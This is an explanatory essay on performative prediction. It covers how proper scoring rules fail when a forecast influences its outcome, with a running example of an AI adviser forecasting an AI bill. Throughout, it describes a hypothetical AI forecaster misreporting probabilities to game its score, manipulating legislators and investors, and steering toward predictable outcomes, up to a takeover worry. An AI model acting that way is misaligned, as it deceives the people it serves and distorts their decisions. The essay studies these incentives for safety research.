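Under the Brier score, an adviser that has reported 70% loses 0.09 if the bill passes and 0.49 if it fails, so it has a stake of 0.40 in the bill passing. If nobody reads the forecast, the adviser can't use it to affect the vote. If legislators do read it, raising the report from 70% to 71% raises the bill's chance of passing by 0.3 points, which lowers the adviser's expected loss by about 0.0012. The forecast is now 0.7 points too high, which adds back about 0.00005, so the gain is about 25 times the penalty. The penalty grows with the square of the error, and once the report reaches 85%, raising it further no longer reduces the expected loss.

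The bank run example comes from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a paper by Oesterheld and colleagues. The paper grew out of a forum post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, which compares the forecaster to a trader holding many securities that each pay $1 if a certain candidate wins. If overpaying slightly for one more security makes the candidate more likely to win, the trader may do so because the purchase raises the value of all the others. The comparison is exact in one respect, since maximising a proper score is mathematically equivalent to trading in a market of this kind.

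The same reasoning covers every smooth, strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event. Write g(p) for the forecaster's stake after reporting p, meaning its score if the event happens minus its score if it does not, with higher scores now better. The rate at which the stake rises with the report, g′(p), determines how heavily the score punishes a small misreport. Oesterheld and colleagues derive a condition that the best report must meet, unless it is exactly 0% or 100%. For a single probability it becomes

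p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. The left side is the amount by which the forecaster overstates the chance. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point, so that f′(p) = 0, or if the forecaster has no stake, so that g(p) = 0. Under the Brier score, the stake vanishes only at 50%.

An honest report therefore earns the best expected score only by coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth response function is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best report is not a fixed point, meaning it doesn't match the probabilities that result from it. They exclude reports that give any outcome a probability of exactly zero. The theorem doesn't show how wrong the best report is, so the error could be small. Random draws of this kind also never produce a perfectly flat response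 function, which is what a weather forecaster faces, since the forecast doesn't affect the weather.

The direction of the misreport depends on which outcome is more likely and on how readers respond. If the bill's fixed point were 30% instead of 70%, with the same slope, the adviser would report 15% and the bill's chance would fall to 25.5%. If the event is instead a disaster, and a higher forecast makes people work harder to prevent it, f(p) might be 0.91 − 0.3p. The correct forecast is again 70%, but the adviser's best report is about 66%, which leaves the true chance at about 71%. An adviser judged on accuracy has a reason to play down a likely disaster, because a stronger warning would make the outcome harder to predict.

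### Could another score fix this?

No strictly proper score prevents this problem. For any such score, and any honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function under which that forecast is the only correct one, yet another forecast has a higher expected score. They begin with a world in which any published forecast comes exactly true, so that f(p) = p. Every forecast is then correct, and the forecaster picks the one with the best expected score. For every strictly proper score, the expected score of a correct forecast, plotted against p, is a curve that sags below the straight line between any two of its points, so some more extreme forecast always has a higher expected score than the original. They then weaken the response very slightly, so that only the original forecast remains correct. This barely changes the expected scores, so the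 more extreme forecast's is still higher.

Scores that are not strictly proper fail to guarantee honesty even when the forecast has no influence, so no score guarantees it in both situations. Boeken and colleagues prove a separate impossibility result without restricting how the forecast affects the outcome. They have to exclude constant scores, which are the same whatever happens and so give a forecaster no incentive either to manipulate the outcome or to be accurate.

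If the people running the adviser already knew that the fixed point was 70%, they could remove its incentive to influence the outcome by adding a penalty of 0.40 to its score whenever the bill passed. The penalty would exactly cancel the adviser's stake in whether the bill passes when it reports 70%, making 70% its best report. But to set the penalty, they would need to know the answer they wanted from the adviser.

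Boeken and colleagues propose a more practical fix: score the forecaster on an estimate of the gap between its forecast and the true probability that the forecast produced. In the bill example, the squared gap, (p − f(p))², is zero at 70% and positive everywhere else, so the adviser gains nothing from influencing the outcome. The gap is hard to estimate, however. If two independent events have the same probability, and their outcomes y₁ and y₂ are each 1 or 0, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals the squared gap on average. A lender that publishes one default rate for many similar borrowers could use this method. But a legislature votes on a bill only once, and no formula applied to a single yes-or-no outcome has the squared gap as its average.

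### How large the misreport can get

Under the Brier score, g(p)/g′(p) equals p − 0.5, so the overstatement is the slope of the response function times the report's distance from 50%. For the bill this is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, the 10.5 points in the table. With more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error is at most the steepest slope times the report's distance from a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability.

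No report can be more than 50 points away from 50%, so under the Brier score, the best report on a yes-or-no event is never wrong by more than half the steepest slope, meaning the fastest rate at which the event's probability changes with the forecast. In the bill's case, that limit is 15 points. If raising the forecast by ten points changed the event's probability by only one point, the limit would be 5 points. This is fairly reassuring for an adviser with little influence, provided that somebody knows how small that influence is.

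The worst cases involve events that were already likely. If the slope stays at 0.3 and the fixed point rises to 79%, the adviser scores best by reporting 100%, although the true chance is then only about 85%. The logarithmic score avoids this because it is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so a forecaster who declares something certain and is wrong suffers an infinite loss. Under that score, the best report on the original bill is about 79.5% and the true chance is about 72.8%, which reduces the error from 10.5 points to under 7. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* estimates the largest error under the logarithmic score at roughly a fifth of the slope. Developers already use this score, with its sign reversed, as the loss when training language models to predict text.

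A forecaster can have a small error and still greatly change the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the true chance of an event is 0.024 + 0.97p for a forecast p of up to 80%, and stays at 80% for higher forecasts. Only a forecast of 80% matches the chance it produces, which makes it the fixed point, and its expected Brier loss is 0.16. If the forecaster publishes 0% instead, the chance falls to 2.4% and the expected loss to 0.024. The forecast is then off by only 2.4 points, less than most human forecasters could hope for, but it has made a likely event very unlikely. More generally, they show that as the slope (0.97 in this example) approaches one, the forecast with the lowest expected loss can be almost as far from the fixed point as possible. But this would require readers to follow the forecast nearly point for point, and nothing in the evidence on releases,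 investment or votes suggests that they follow anyone so closely.

### Exponential scores

The formula for the best report also suggests how to design a better score. The misreport is small wherever the penalty for misreporting, g′(p), is large compared with the stake, g(p). An exponential function keeps this ratio fixed, because if g(p) = e^(Kp), then g′(p) is always K times g(p). The score with this stake pays

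e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens, and e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it does not.

This score is strictly proper, and the gap between the best report and the true chance is at most L/K, where L is the steepest slope of the response function. Oesterheld and colleagues use scores of this type to prove that, for yes-or-no events, a designer who knows an upper limit on L can make the best report as close to honest as desired. With K = 30, the adviser's best report on the bill is 71.4%, and the true chance is 70.4%.

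Unfortunately, the penalties become very uneven. The penalty for a small misreport is proportional to g′(p), so with K = 30 it is e⁹ (about 8,100) times as large near 80% as near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would realistically pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI model trained on such a score might forecast well near two thirds but badly near one half, where errors would barely affect its score.

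They also prove that any score with the same guarantee has this defect. To keep the misreport below some small ε for every response function with slopes up to L, the penalty must be at least roughly L/ε times the stake. The stake must then grow exponentially with p. Halving the permitted error roughly squares the imbalance. Ignoring extreme probabilities does not solve the problem, because the imbalance already appears between 25% and 75%.

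The exponential score has another drawback for laws and investments. Its stake is positive at every p, so the adviser always scores better if the event happens. An adviser that forecast a 20% chance of a bill passing would still prefer it to pass, whereas a Brier-scored adviser would prefer that only if its forecast were above 50%.

### Three or more outcomes

Now suppose the legislature can also postpone the bill. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper score can bring the best report arbitrarily close to honesty for every response function of a given steepness.

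In the proof, a forecast is now a point in a triangle whose corners are the three certainties. Imagine a surface over the triangle whose height at each point is that forecast's expected score when it matches the true probabilities, and draw its contour lines as on a map. The forecaster's stake now has a direction, which is straight uphill, at right angles to the contour. Where a contour bends gently, the forecaster loses little expected score by shifting its report along it, because the stake barely changes direction. Suppose that readers react to this shift by moving the true probabilities uphill. For instance, the adviser might move probability from "fails" to "postponed", and the legislators might respond by passing the bill. The forecaster then gains more from the reaction than it loses by misreporting.

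With three outcomes, no score can deter this, because every contour would have to bend sharply along its whole length, and a contour that surrounds a region of a given size has to bend gently somewhere. The exponential scores work with two outcomes because the triangle shrinks to a line, which has no sideways direction.

The theorem rules out a perfect score, but the unavoidable error may be small enough for a designer to accept. When influence is weak, the proof guarantees an error of at least about 0.013L, which is about a tenth of a percentage point for L = 0.1. The true minimum could be a good deal higher, though nobody has shown that it is.

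Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to measure the errors under the Brier score. They generated 1,000 random response functions for events with five outcomes and abandoned 52 that took more than two minutes to compute, leaving 948. For each one, they found the best report and measured its distance from the true probabilities it produced. The average distance was 0.100, and a quarter of the cases were above 0.138. These are Euclidean distances over all five probabilities, so 0.100 is equivalent to overstating one outcome by about seven percentage points and understating another by the same amount. The best reports were further from the fixed points, at an average distance of 0.152.

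In these simulations, errors tended to be larger when the fixed point, which is the correct forecast, was further from even odds. This distance had a correlation of 0.41 with the error, compared with 0.31 for the steepness of the response function. An adviser's influence would therefore be a poor guide to how much it misreports unless one also knew what it was forecasting.

The researchers acknowledge that these are toy settings. The response functions were linear and randomly generated, so there is no reason to expect them to resemble a legislature's response. They also gave the forecast a great deal of influence, since the five probabilities depended only on it. The average error of 0.100 shows that large misreports are common within the model, but it is not an estimate for any real adviser.

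### Several correct forecasts

In the bank-run example, the forecasts 10%, 60% and 90% were all correct. The same response function can describe a better outcome, such as an AI company successfully raising money. The adviser publishes the chance that the funding round will succeed, and investors want to join only if they expect enough others to join.

If the adviser publishes 10%, most investors stay away, and the funding round has a 10% chance of succeeding. If it publishes 90%, they invest, and the chance is 90%. The expected Brier loss of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, and 0.24 at 60%. The Brier score therefore penalizes the 60% forecast much more than the other two, which get the same expected score even though the company will probably get its money at 90% and probably won't at 10%.

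This preference for extremes is general. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proves that under any strictly proper score, either all the fixed points above a given one score better than it, or all those below it do. A fixed point between two others is therefore never the best of the three. If the score treats the two outcomes symmetrically, as the Brier score does, the fixed point furthest from 50% scores best. Asymmetric scores can favour either outcome. Suppose the adviser receives a bonus of one point whenever the round succeeds. If its report can't influence the outcome, the bonus doesn't change which report is best, but if it can, the adviser now prefers 90% to 10%. Two scores that reward honesty equally well in ordinary forecasting can thus push an influential forecaster towards opposite outcomes, and a designer thinking only of ordinary forecasting might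 choose between them without noticing this.

An adviser can score better still by publishing an incorrect forecast. If it publishes 100%, the true chance is 94.6% and its expected loss falls to 0.054, the lowest available. Forecasts of 10% and 90% tie, so the score favours the company only because of how investors happen to respond to forecasts near the top of the range. The calculation would be the same whether the company had a useful product or a fraudulent one.

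*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* raises a much larger worry, that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or under the control of an AI. One forecast of a funding round is very far from that. According to the post, a single yes-or-no prediction may not change the world much, but the effects could add up over many predictions, or over one prediction with a great many possible outcomes. The theorems give the direction of the incentive, but they don't establish whether any forecaster could push the world that far, and nobody knows how to write down a response function for "the world".

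### Auditing the forecaster

So far the adviser has worked alone and unsupervised. Some proposals add other forecasters. Markets with many small traders can keep prices close to a fixed point, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has forecasters compete for scores that sum to zero. Others would investigate the forecaster and fine it for lying. A regulator that suspects a financial institution of misreporting a key figure can demand its documents, and perhaps something similar would work for forecasts.

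Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, analysed this idea. In his main model the probability drifts towards the forecast. If the original probability is r and the expert reports p, the new probability is αp + (1 − α)r, where α measures the expert's influence. The expert also faces an audit, which is likelier to catch it the further its report is from r. With the simplest version of this assumption, the expected fine is (k/2)(p − r)², where k combines the strictness of the audit with the size of the fine. Under the Brier score, the expert's best report is

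r + α(2r − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

as long as k is large enough to keep the denominator positive and the result lies between 0 and 1.

The bill has this form, with α = 0.3 and r = 70%. Without an audit, k = 0 and the formula gives 85% again. If k = 4, the best report falls to 72.5%. Lowering it to 71% requires k = 11.2. The expected fine for reporting 85% would then be 0.126, fourteen times what the adviser stood to gain from that report.

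The best report never quite reaches 70%, however large the fine. Chan proves this for every strictly proper score and every original probability except 0%, 50% and 100%. Close to the truth, the expected fine grows with the square of the misreport, while the gain from influence grows in direct proportion to it, so the gain from a small enough misreport always exceeds the expected fine. Heavy fines do bring the best report within one percentage point of the truth, which may be acceptable in practice.

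Chan's solution is to pay the expert a flat fee and keep the audit. The expert then has no stake in the event, so any fine, however small, makes honesty the expert's best choice. The flat fee is the constant score that Boeken and colleagues set aside, and the audit adds the reason to be truthful that such a score lacks. The audit doesn't obviously give the expert a reason to be well informed. Chan assumes the expert already knows the true probability, and he acknowledges that a real expert would have to learn it, which takes effort that a flat fee doesn't reward.

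The audit also requires someone to know roughly what the honest forecast was. Chan admits that his formula assumes this knowledge and that a false forecast may look just as plausible as a true one. When forecasts influence outcomes, it is also unclear which probability the auditor should use. The bill has a 55% chance of passing if nobody reads the forecast, but a 70% chance if the adviser publishes 70%, which is the only forecast that would be correct once published. An auditor who took 55% as the truth would fine the adviser for publishing the correct forecast.

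The same ambiguity affects Chan's second model, in which extreme forecasts push the probability back towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. He again counts the original probability as the honest report. But if that probability is 70% and the expert publishes it, the true chance becomes 66.8%, so the forecast his audit rewards is wrong by about three points. Chan says that what counts as manipulation needs more work, since an expert can't avoid influencing the outcome when every possible forecast changes it.

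How to fine an AI is even less clear, and Chan leaves the question open. Developers could presumably lower the system's training score whenever they caught it misreporting, but they would first need a way to determine its internal forecast.

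## How training can teach a forecaster to use its influence

If the adviser knows how legislators respond and picks the report with the best expected score, it publishes 85% on the AI bill. Whether a real system acquires that knowledge and that habit depends largely on whether its training ever rewards it for a forecast's effect on the outcome.

### Retraining on past outcomes

Suppose many legislatures vote on bills like this one every year, and they all respond to forecasts the same way. Before anyone reads the adviser's forecasts, 55% of the bills pass, so its developers train it to report 55%. It publishes that forecast the following year, and 65.5% of the bills pass. The developers retrain it on each year's results, so its forecasts go through the same corrections as before: 65.5%, 68.7%, 69.6% and eventually 70%.

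Machine learning researchers call this repeated risk minimisation. In each round, the developers deploy the model with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out Perdomo and colleagues' proof that the rounds converge on a single stable model if the model's influence is weak enough. Let ε be the maximum shift in outcomes per unit change in the model, γ the minimum upward curvature of the loss, and β the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change. Retraining converges whenever ε < γ/β, and each round multiplies the remaining distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single probability under the Brier score, γ and β are both 2, so the slope of the response function must stay below one, as it does for the bill.

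Retraining doesn't reach 85% because it treats last year's results as fixed. As the report p rises, the expected Brier loss changes at the rate

2(p − f(p)) − f′(p)(2p − 1).

The first term is the effect of changing the report while the bill's chance of passing stays fixed. The second is the effect of changing that chance. Retraining uses only the first term, which is zero at 70%. The second term is −0.12 there, so a procedure that used both would keep raising the report to 85%, where the two terms cancel out.

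A retrained adviser has no incentive to overstate the bill's chance, but it still affects outcomes, sometimes arbitrarily. In the example of the AI company raising money, the correct forecasts were 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose similar companies raise money every year. If the adviser starts at 50%, retraining brings it down to 10.7% after eleven rounds, on its way to 10%. If it starts at 70%, it climbs to 90%. At the tipping point of 60%, the response function has a slope of about 1.2, which is too steep for the convergence theorem. Advisers that started at 59% and 61% would end up 80 points apart, both perfectly calibrated. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never count against it.

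Sometimes the score-maximising procedure settles on a forecast when the stable-seeking one cannot, but the results are worse. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For a certain type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the hospital fully retrains its model each round, the prediction alternates between 90% and 20% forever, because a prediction of 90% brings extra care and a prediction of 20% prevents it. A model that optimises its score predicts exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care and 90% of them die. Its expected Brier loss is 0.13, compared with about 0.41 for a prediction slightly above the threshold. With full retraining, the patients would at least get extra care every other round.

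### Unintended routes

Few developers would deliberately train an adviser to exploit its readers. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways a model could come to do so anyway: searching over possible predictions, selection among models, generalising from historical data, and training methods that don't use gradients.

Search is the most direct way a forecaster can come to use its influence. A designer might build an adviser that drafts several forecasts, estimates the score each would earn, and publishes the one with the highest estimate. If it considers 55%, 70%, 85% and 100% for the AI bill, and its estimates account for how legislators will react, it publishes 85%. This can happen even if the designer never thought about influence. A model might also learn to search this way during training, without being designed to.

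Training without gradients could have the same effect more slowly. Ordinary gradient training adjusts a model in the direction that would have reduced its error on recorded outcomes, which corresponds to the first term of the formula above. Evolutionary methods instead make random changes to a model and keep the versions that score best. Suppose one version of the adviser reports 65% and another 75%, each for its own group of legislatures. Their expected losses are 0.217 and 0.205, so the developers will tend to keep the second version, and repeating this process will eventually bring the adviser's report to 85%. A developer who rewrote the adviser's instructions by trial and error, keeping whatever improved its published record, would be doing much the same thing.

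### Choosing advisers by their record

Selection can also happen after training, when users decide which adviser to keep. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists economic competition as one of the selection pressures that could favour influence. We can work out how strong this pressure would be for the AI bill.

Three hypothetical advisers each forecast similar bills in a separate group of legislatures. The first has no readers, honestly reports 55%, and has an expected loss of 0.2475. Legislators read the other two. The second honestly reports 70% and has an expected loss of 0.210, while the third overstates the chance at 85% and has an expected loss of 0.201. After 100 votes each, the second adviser would have a better record than the first about 98% of the time. The third would have a better record than the second only about 60% of the time, rising to 79% after 1,000 votes.

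Being read improves an adviser's record about four times as much as exploiting its readers does. Users who keep the adviser with the best record would therefore select for influence, even if every adviser were honest and training had never rewarded influence. A good record will also probably attract more readers, which may increase the adviser's influence and improve its record further.

This pressure is weaker when advisers answer the same questions. If one adviser's forecast moves the AI bill's chances to 70%, a rival that reads the forecast in time can also report 70% and score just as well. Buyers can already compare AI forecasters on shared questions in contests such as the Metaculus Cup. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* charts the scores of the five best AI entrants in successive cups since summer 2024. Advisers who sell private forecasts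 to different clients have no common test.

There is no evidence yet that users have selected an AI adviser for its influence, and differences in skill between advisers could easily hide the effect. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) improved a model's Brier score by 0.025 through ordinary training on questions the model couldn't affect. That improvement is nearly three times the adviser's gain from overstating the bill's chance, but smaller than its gain from being read.

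### Training on outcomes the forecaster could not affect

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is an early version of the worry. In it, a team building a machine that learns to predict anything argues about whether training it for accuracy could lead it to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

One reply is that this depends on the training data. If developers train the machine only on events it could not have affected, influence never improves its score, so training gives it no incentive to seek influence. Two days after Demski's story, John Maxwell offered a different reassurance in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019). The machine might have an accurate picture of the world, including the computer it runs on, without recognizing that computer's predictions as its own.

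A month later, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell described how self-fulfilling prophecies could still arise. The machine's model of the world only has to include a predictor, existing now or soon, whose forecasts always seem to come true. To forecast the AI bill, the machine might start at 55%, work out what would happen if a trusted predictor announced that number, and revise its estimate to 65.5%. If it keeps revising until the estimate stops changing, it arrives at 70%. These are the same steps as in retraining, but they all happen within one calculation.

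A more general reply is that historical data neither reward nor penalise influence-seeking. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein make this argument in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Suppose that one model reports the probability it believes, and another reports whichever number it expects to score best. Under a proper score, they give identical answers to every question whose outcome they can't affect, so no amount of historical data can show developers which one they have trained. When the adviser starts publishing forecasts of the AI bill, the model that maximises its score reports 85%. The honest one might report 55% or 70%, because historical data also don't settle whether it should predict what happens if its forecast is published or what happens if it isn't. The arXiv version of *Joint Scoring Rules* describes the same scenario,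 in which developers train a model only on historical data and then deploy it where it knows it can influence the outcome.

The training data are also consistent with other habits. After publishing a forecast, an AI adviser might get a chance to help make it come true, for example if legislators ask it to brief them on the bill. A model whose goal was to be right in the end would take this chance, while a model whose goal was only to make the best forecast it could at the time would ignore it. Such chances never arise with resolved questions, so both models would have performed equally well in training.

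Hudson and Treutlein also give a reason to expect honesty. An honest model and a score-maximising model both have to estimate the probability, but the score-maximiser then has to calculate what to report, and this extra step never improves its score in training. Training may therefore favour the simpler, honest policy. When several forecasts would be correct, an honest oracle would also not favour the most predictable outcome, as a score-maximiser would, though something else would still have to determine which forecast it gives.

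The simplicity argument seems more convincing for a small model that has only ever learned to forecast. Developers usually build AI forecasters from general language models already trained extensively on tasks where it helps to work out what earns a reward, so the extra calculation may not be much of a burden for them. Hudson and Treutlein themselves think that an oracle blind to all its effects on the world is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to make it more likely.

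### Language models trained on resolved questions

Since early 2025, researchers have trained language models to forecast by rewarding them for being right about real events. In reinforcement learning, the training program scores the model's forecasts and updates the model to make forecasts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward is usually the negative Brier score. An early paper, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), used a simpler method. It ranked pairs of a model's forecasts by how close they came to the outcomes of resolved Polymarket questions and trained the model to prefer the closer one, which improved accuracy by 7–10%.

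Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, and then on 100,000 more computer-generated ones. The model saw each question once, in date order, with news headlines from before the forecast date. On 1,265 later questions, the best version had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Polymarket's prices still did much better, at 0.151.

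Most later projects have also trained on events that were already over. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, explain that waiting for events to resolve makes training too slow, so they generated about 52,000 questions from old news articles. They rewarded a combination of accuracy and an adapted Brier score, and their 8-billion-parameter model became competitive with much larger ones. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the survey of performative prediction, was one of its developers. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used proper scores to train a 32-billion-parameter model on resolved events, hiding all information from after the time of each forecast. The model's Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error halved.

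Mantic's training is more directly relevant because Mantic sells forecasts. Mantic and Thinking Machines trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 past yes-or-no questions, using a Brier reward. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where higher is better, about the same as the best general models.

The newest of these projects lets the model do its own research. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,028 resolved Polymarket events, each from several past dates, with a news archive that stopped at the date of the forecast. The reward was again the negative Brier score, with penalties for badly formatted answers. On one set of later events, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Many of these questions had more than two options, and giving each option equal odds scores 0.771.

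In all these projects, the events had resolved before the model made its training forecasts, so nobody could have acted on those forecasts. The training therefore can't have rewarded influence, and the only uncertainty is how the model generalises. The data may still contain plenty of evidence that forecasts affect outcomes, because people could read Polymarket's prices while the events were undecided. AlphaBet's model can also write and run simulations, so a model like it would have the tools to estimate a response function if developers deployed it as an adviser.

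*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to making influence possible because it trains models on events that haven't happened yet. Every evening, the system collects 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model searches the web, gives a probability, and receives its negative Brier score about a day later. The system discards the roughly 36% of questions that have no retrievable answer by then. Three small models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, improved over eight days of training. The system stores the forecasts until it can score them, and the paper describes no step that publishes them. Even if someone had read them, it's hard to see how a small research model could have affected many of the outcomes.

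### If developers trained on published forecasts

A company that runs a popular adviser might well want to train it on the adviser's own published record, which is free and always growing. A detail of the training algorithm determines whether this would teach the adviser to exploit its influence.

An algorithm that compares scores across different bills would act like the evolutionary method and push the adviser towards 85%. But most of these projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the company publishes one answer from the group, the same outcome determines every answer's score. Suppose the group has two answers, 65% and 75%. If the company publishes 75%, the bill's chance becomes 71.5%, and the expected loss is 0.003 lower for the 75% answer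 than for the 65% answer. If it publishes 65%, the chance becomes 68.5%, and the 65% answer has the lower expected loss by the same amount. If the company chooses between them at random, the two effects cancel, and the adviser stays at 70% on average. This is only a calculation for the bill example, and none of the papers tests it.

Standard GRPO also divides the rewards by their spread within the group, which can encourage overconfidence. Under the Brier score, a confident forecaster should gain a little from being right and lose a lot from being wrong. Dividing by the spread makes these gains and losses more equal, so the penalty for being confidently wrong is too small relative to the reward for being right. When Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model this way without other safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9%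 without the division, and some were exactly 0% or 100%. Ye and colleagues prove that for questions with several options, the division can make training favour forecasts that differ from the true probabilities, though not always overconfident ones.

An adviser that reports 85% when 70% would be correct might have learned to influence legislators, or it might have learned from badly scaled rewards. Readers could not tell which from its published forecasts alone.

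An adviser that updates its forecasts could also learn to use early forecasts to make later ones easier. AlphaBet rewards each forecast only for its own accuracy, even when the model carries notes from one date to the next. Ye and colleagues leave crediting earlier steps for improving later forecasts to future work. This would encourage useful note-taking, but if the forecasts were public, it could also reward an early forecast that pushed the AI bill towards certain passage. The adviser might learn to make a forecast that scores poorly in March if that forecast makes the vote easier to predict in June.

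No one seems to have published a test of whether current language models account for their own influence when forecasting. Researchers could build a simple one from the bill example by giving a model the response function, telling it that its forecast will be published and scored, and asking for a probability. An answer near 55% would suggest that the model ignores its influence, one near 70% that it is trying to be correct after publication, and one near 85% that it is trying to maximise its score. Since stating the formula turns the question into arithmetic, a second version could describe the legislators in ordinary language and tell the model in half the trials that nobody will read its forecast before the vote. An honest forecast also rises from 55% to 70% when the model expects readers, so researchers would have to check whether its forecast went above 70% before concluding that it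 was using its influence to raise its score.

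## What a good track record shows when the forecaster has influence

An adviser's average Brier loss combines the forecast's squared error, (p − q)², with the event's unpredictability, q(1 − q), where p is the forecast probability and q is the true chance after publication. The average doesn't show how much each contributes. The table separates the two for the AI bill.

| Published forecast | True chance q | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
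|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65.5% | 0.011 | 0.226 | 0.237 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |

Forecasts of 55% and 85% each miss the true chance by 10.5 points. Their losses differ only because the higher forecast makes the vote more predictable.

With enough similar votes, an outsider can detect the adviser's overstatement by checking calibration, meaning whether events the adviser gave an 85% chance happen about 85% of the time. Only 74.5% of these bills would pass, and after about 70 votes the gap would exceed two standard errors. The same check can't detect the influence of an adviser that honestly publishes 70%, because 70% of those bills do pass. An outsider can't tell from the record that only 55% would have passed if the adviser had published no forecast.

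### Accuracy without foresight

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always learn to predict social events accurately, however its predictions affect them. This sounds as if it contradicts the example of the regulator, for whom no forecast of a model's release could be correct. The explanation is that Perdomo defines accuracy by a collection of tests, each of which is a way of weighting cases. The forecasts pass a test c if the average of

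c(x, p) × (y − p)

is close to zero, where x is what the forecaster knew about the case, p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

The simplest test gives every case the same weight, so the forecaster passes if its average forecast matches the share of events that happened. Perdomo reads the 1954 papers as using this standard. Other tests might count only bills about data centres, or give more weight to forecasts near 70%, so the forecaster must also be right on average within those groups. Forecasts that pass every test in the collection are called multicalibrated. The proof covers any finite collection of tests whose weights change continuously with the forecast, even if the response function is discontinuous.

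The forecaster doesn't need to know the response function, because it can publish forecasts, watch the results and offset its past errors. If equal weighting is the only test, the algorithm that Perdomo uses reduces to forecasting 100% if the number of bills passed so far is at least the sum of its past forecasts, and 0% otherwise. The number passed is then always either equal to that sum or one below it. After 100 votes, the average forecast is within one percentage point of the pass rate, whatever the legislators do and however little the forecaster knows about them.

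With more tests, the algorithm gives more weight to past errors on similar cases with similar forecasts, and looks for a forecast that makes the weighted errors cancel out, so that the next outcome can't reinforce an existing bias. The average error on each test shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes four times as many forecasts. The finished forecaster picks at random among the rules it used along the way.

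The example of the regulator who steps in only when the forecast exceeds 50% shows how weak this kind of accuracy can be. Suppose the adviser forecasts many such releases and publishes 49% and 51% equally often. Companies release 80% of the models after a forecast of 49% and 20% after a forecast of 51%. The forecasts average 50%, and companies release 50% of the models overall.

This adviser would look perfectly calibrated on a chart that groups all forecasts between 45% and 55%, even though each of its forecasts is 31 points off. It also shows no foresight, since anyone who knew the regulator's rule could have read its forecasts and correctly said 80% or 20% instead. A chart that put 49% and 51% in separate groups would reveal these errors. But the weights in Perdomo's tests can't change abruptly at 50%, so the adviser can pass any of the tests by moving its two forecasts close enough together.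 If the collection included every possible test, each forecast would have to be correct, which the regulator makes impossible.

Perdomo himself objects that such forecasts can leave events needlessly unpredictable. In his example, the true chance is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts. A forecaster can pass the tests by choosing at random between 50% and a slightly higher number. The event then happens about half the time, and the expected Brier loss is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast could produce. Publishing 0% would make the true chance 1%, and publishing 100% would make it 99%, so either forecast would have an expected loss of only 0.01.

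Perdomo concludes from this that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. That makes sense for a hospital that predicts disease in order to prevent it, but is much less attractive when the event is a vote on a law. The score also gives no reason to steer towards 100% instead of 0%, since both earn 0.01. Perdomo notes that a designer could use a loss that rewards a particular outcome, but somebody would then have to decide whether the bill should pass, which is the legislators' job.

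The 1954 papers proved that accurate forecasts exist, and this result adds a procedure for making them. Perdomo also shows that forecasts which pass suitable tests are stable, so this procedure leads to the same kind of forecast as successful retraining. Outcomes then look as if they were drawn from the forecaster's own probabilities, and an observer could easily conclude that the forecaster was very good and had no influence.

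### Scoring only the error

If influence pays by making events more predictable, a judge could leave predictability out of the score. This is the fix that Boeken and colleagues propose. Their general formula for yes-or-no events extends the two-outcome product to any number of outcomes n from two upwards. If the adviser gave them all the probability p, and a share s of them happened, the estimate is

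(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

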